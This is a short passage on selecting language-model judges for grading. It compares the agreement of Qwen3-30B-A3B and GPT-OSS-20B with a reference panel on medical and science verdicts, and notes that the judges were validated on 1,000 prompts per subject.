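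A judge's size is a poor predictor of whether it is accurate enough. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with the panel on only 61.9% of medical verdicts, mostly because it credited items too easily. GPT-OSS-20B, with about a sixth of GPT-OSS-120B's parameters, reached 90.4% in medicine and 90.8% in science. Mahmoud and colleagues measured agreement on answers to 1,000 prompts per subject before choosing their judges, which took much less grading than a whole training run.
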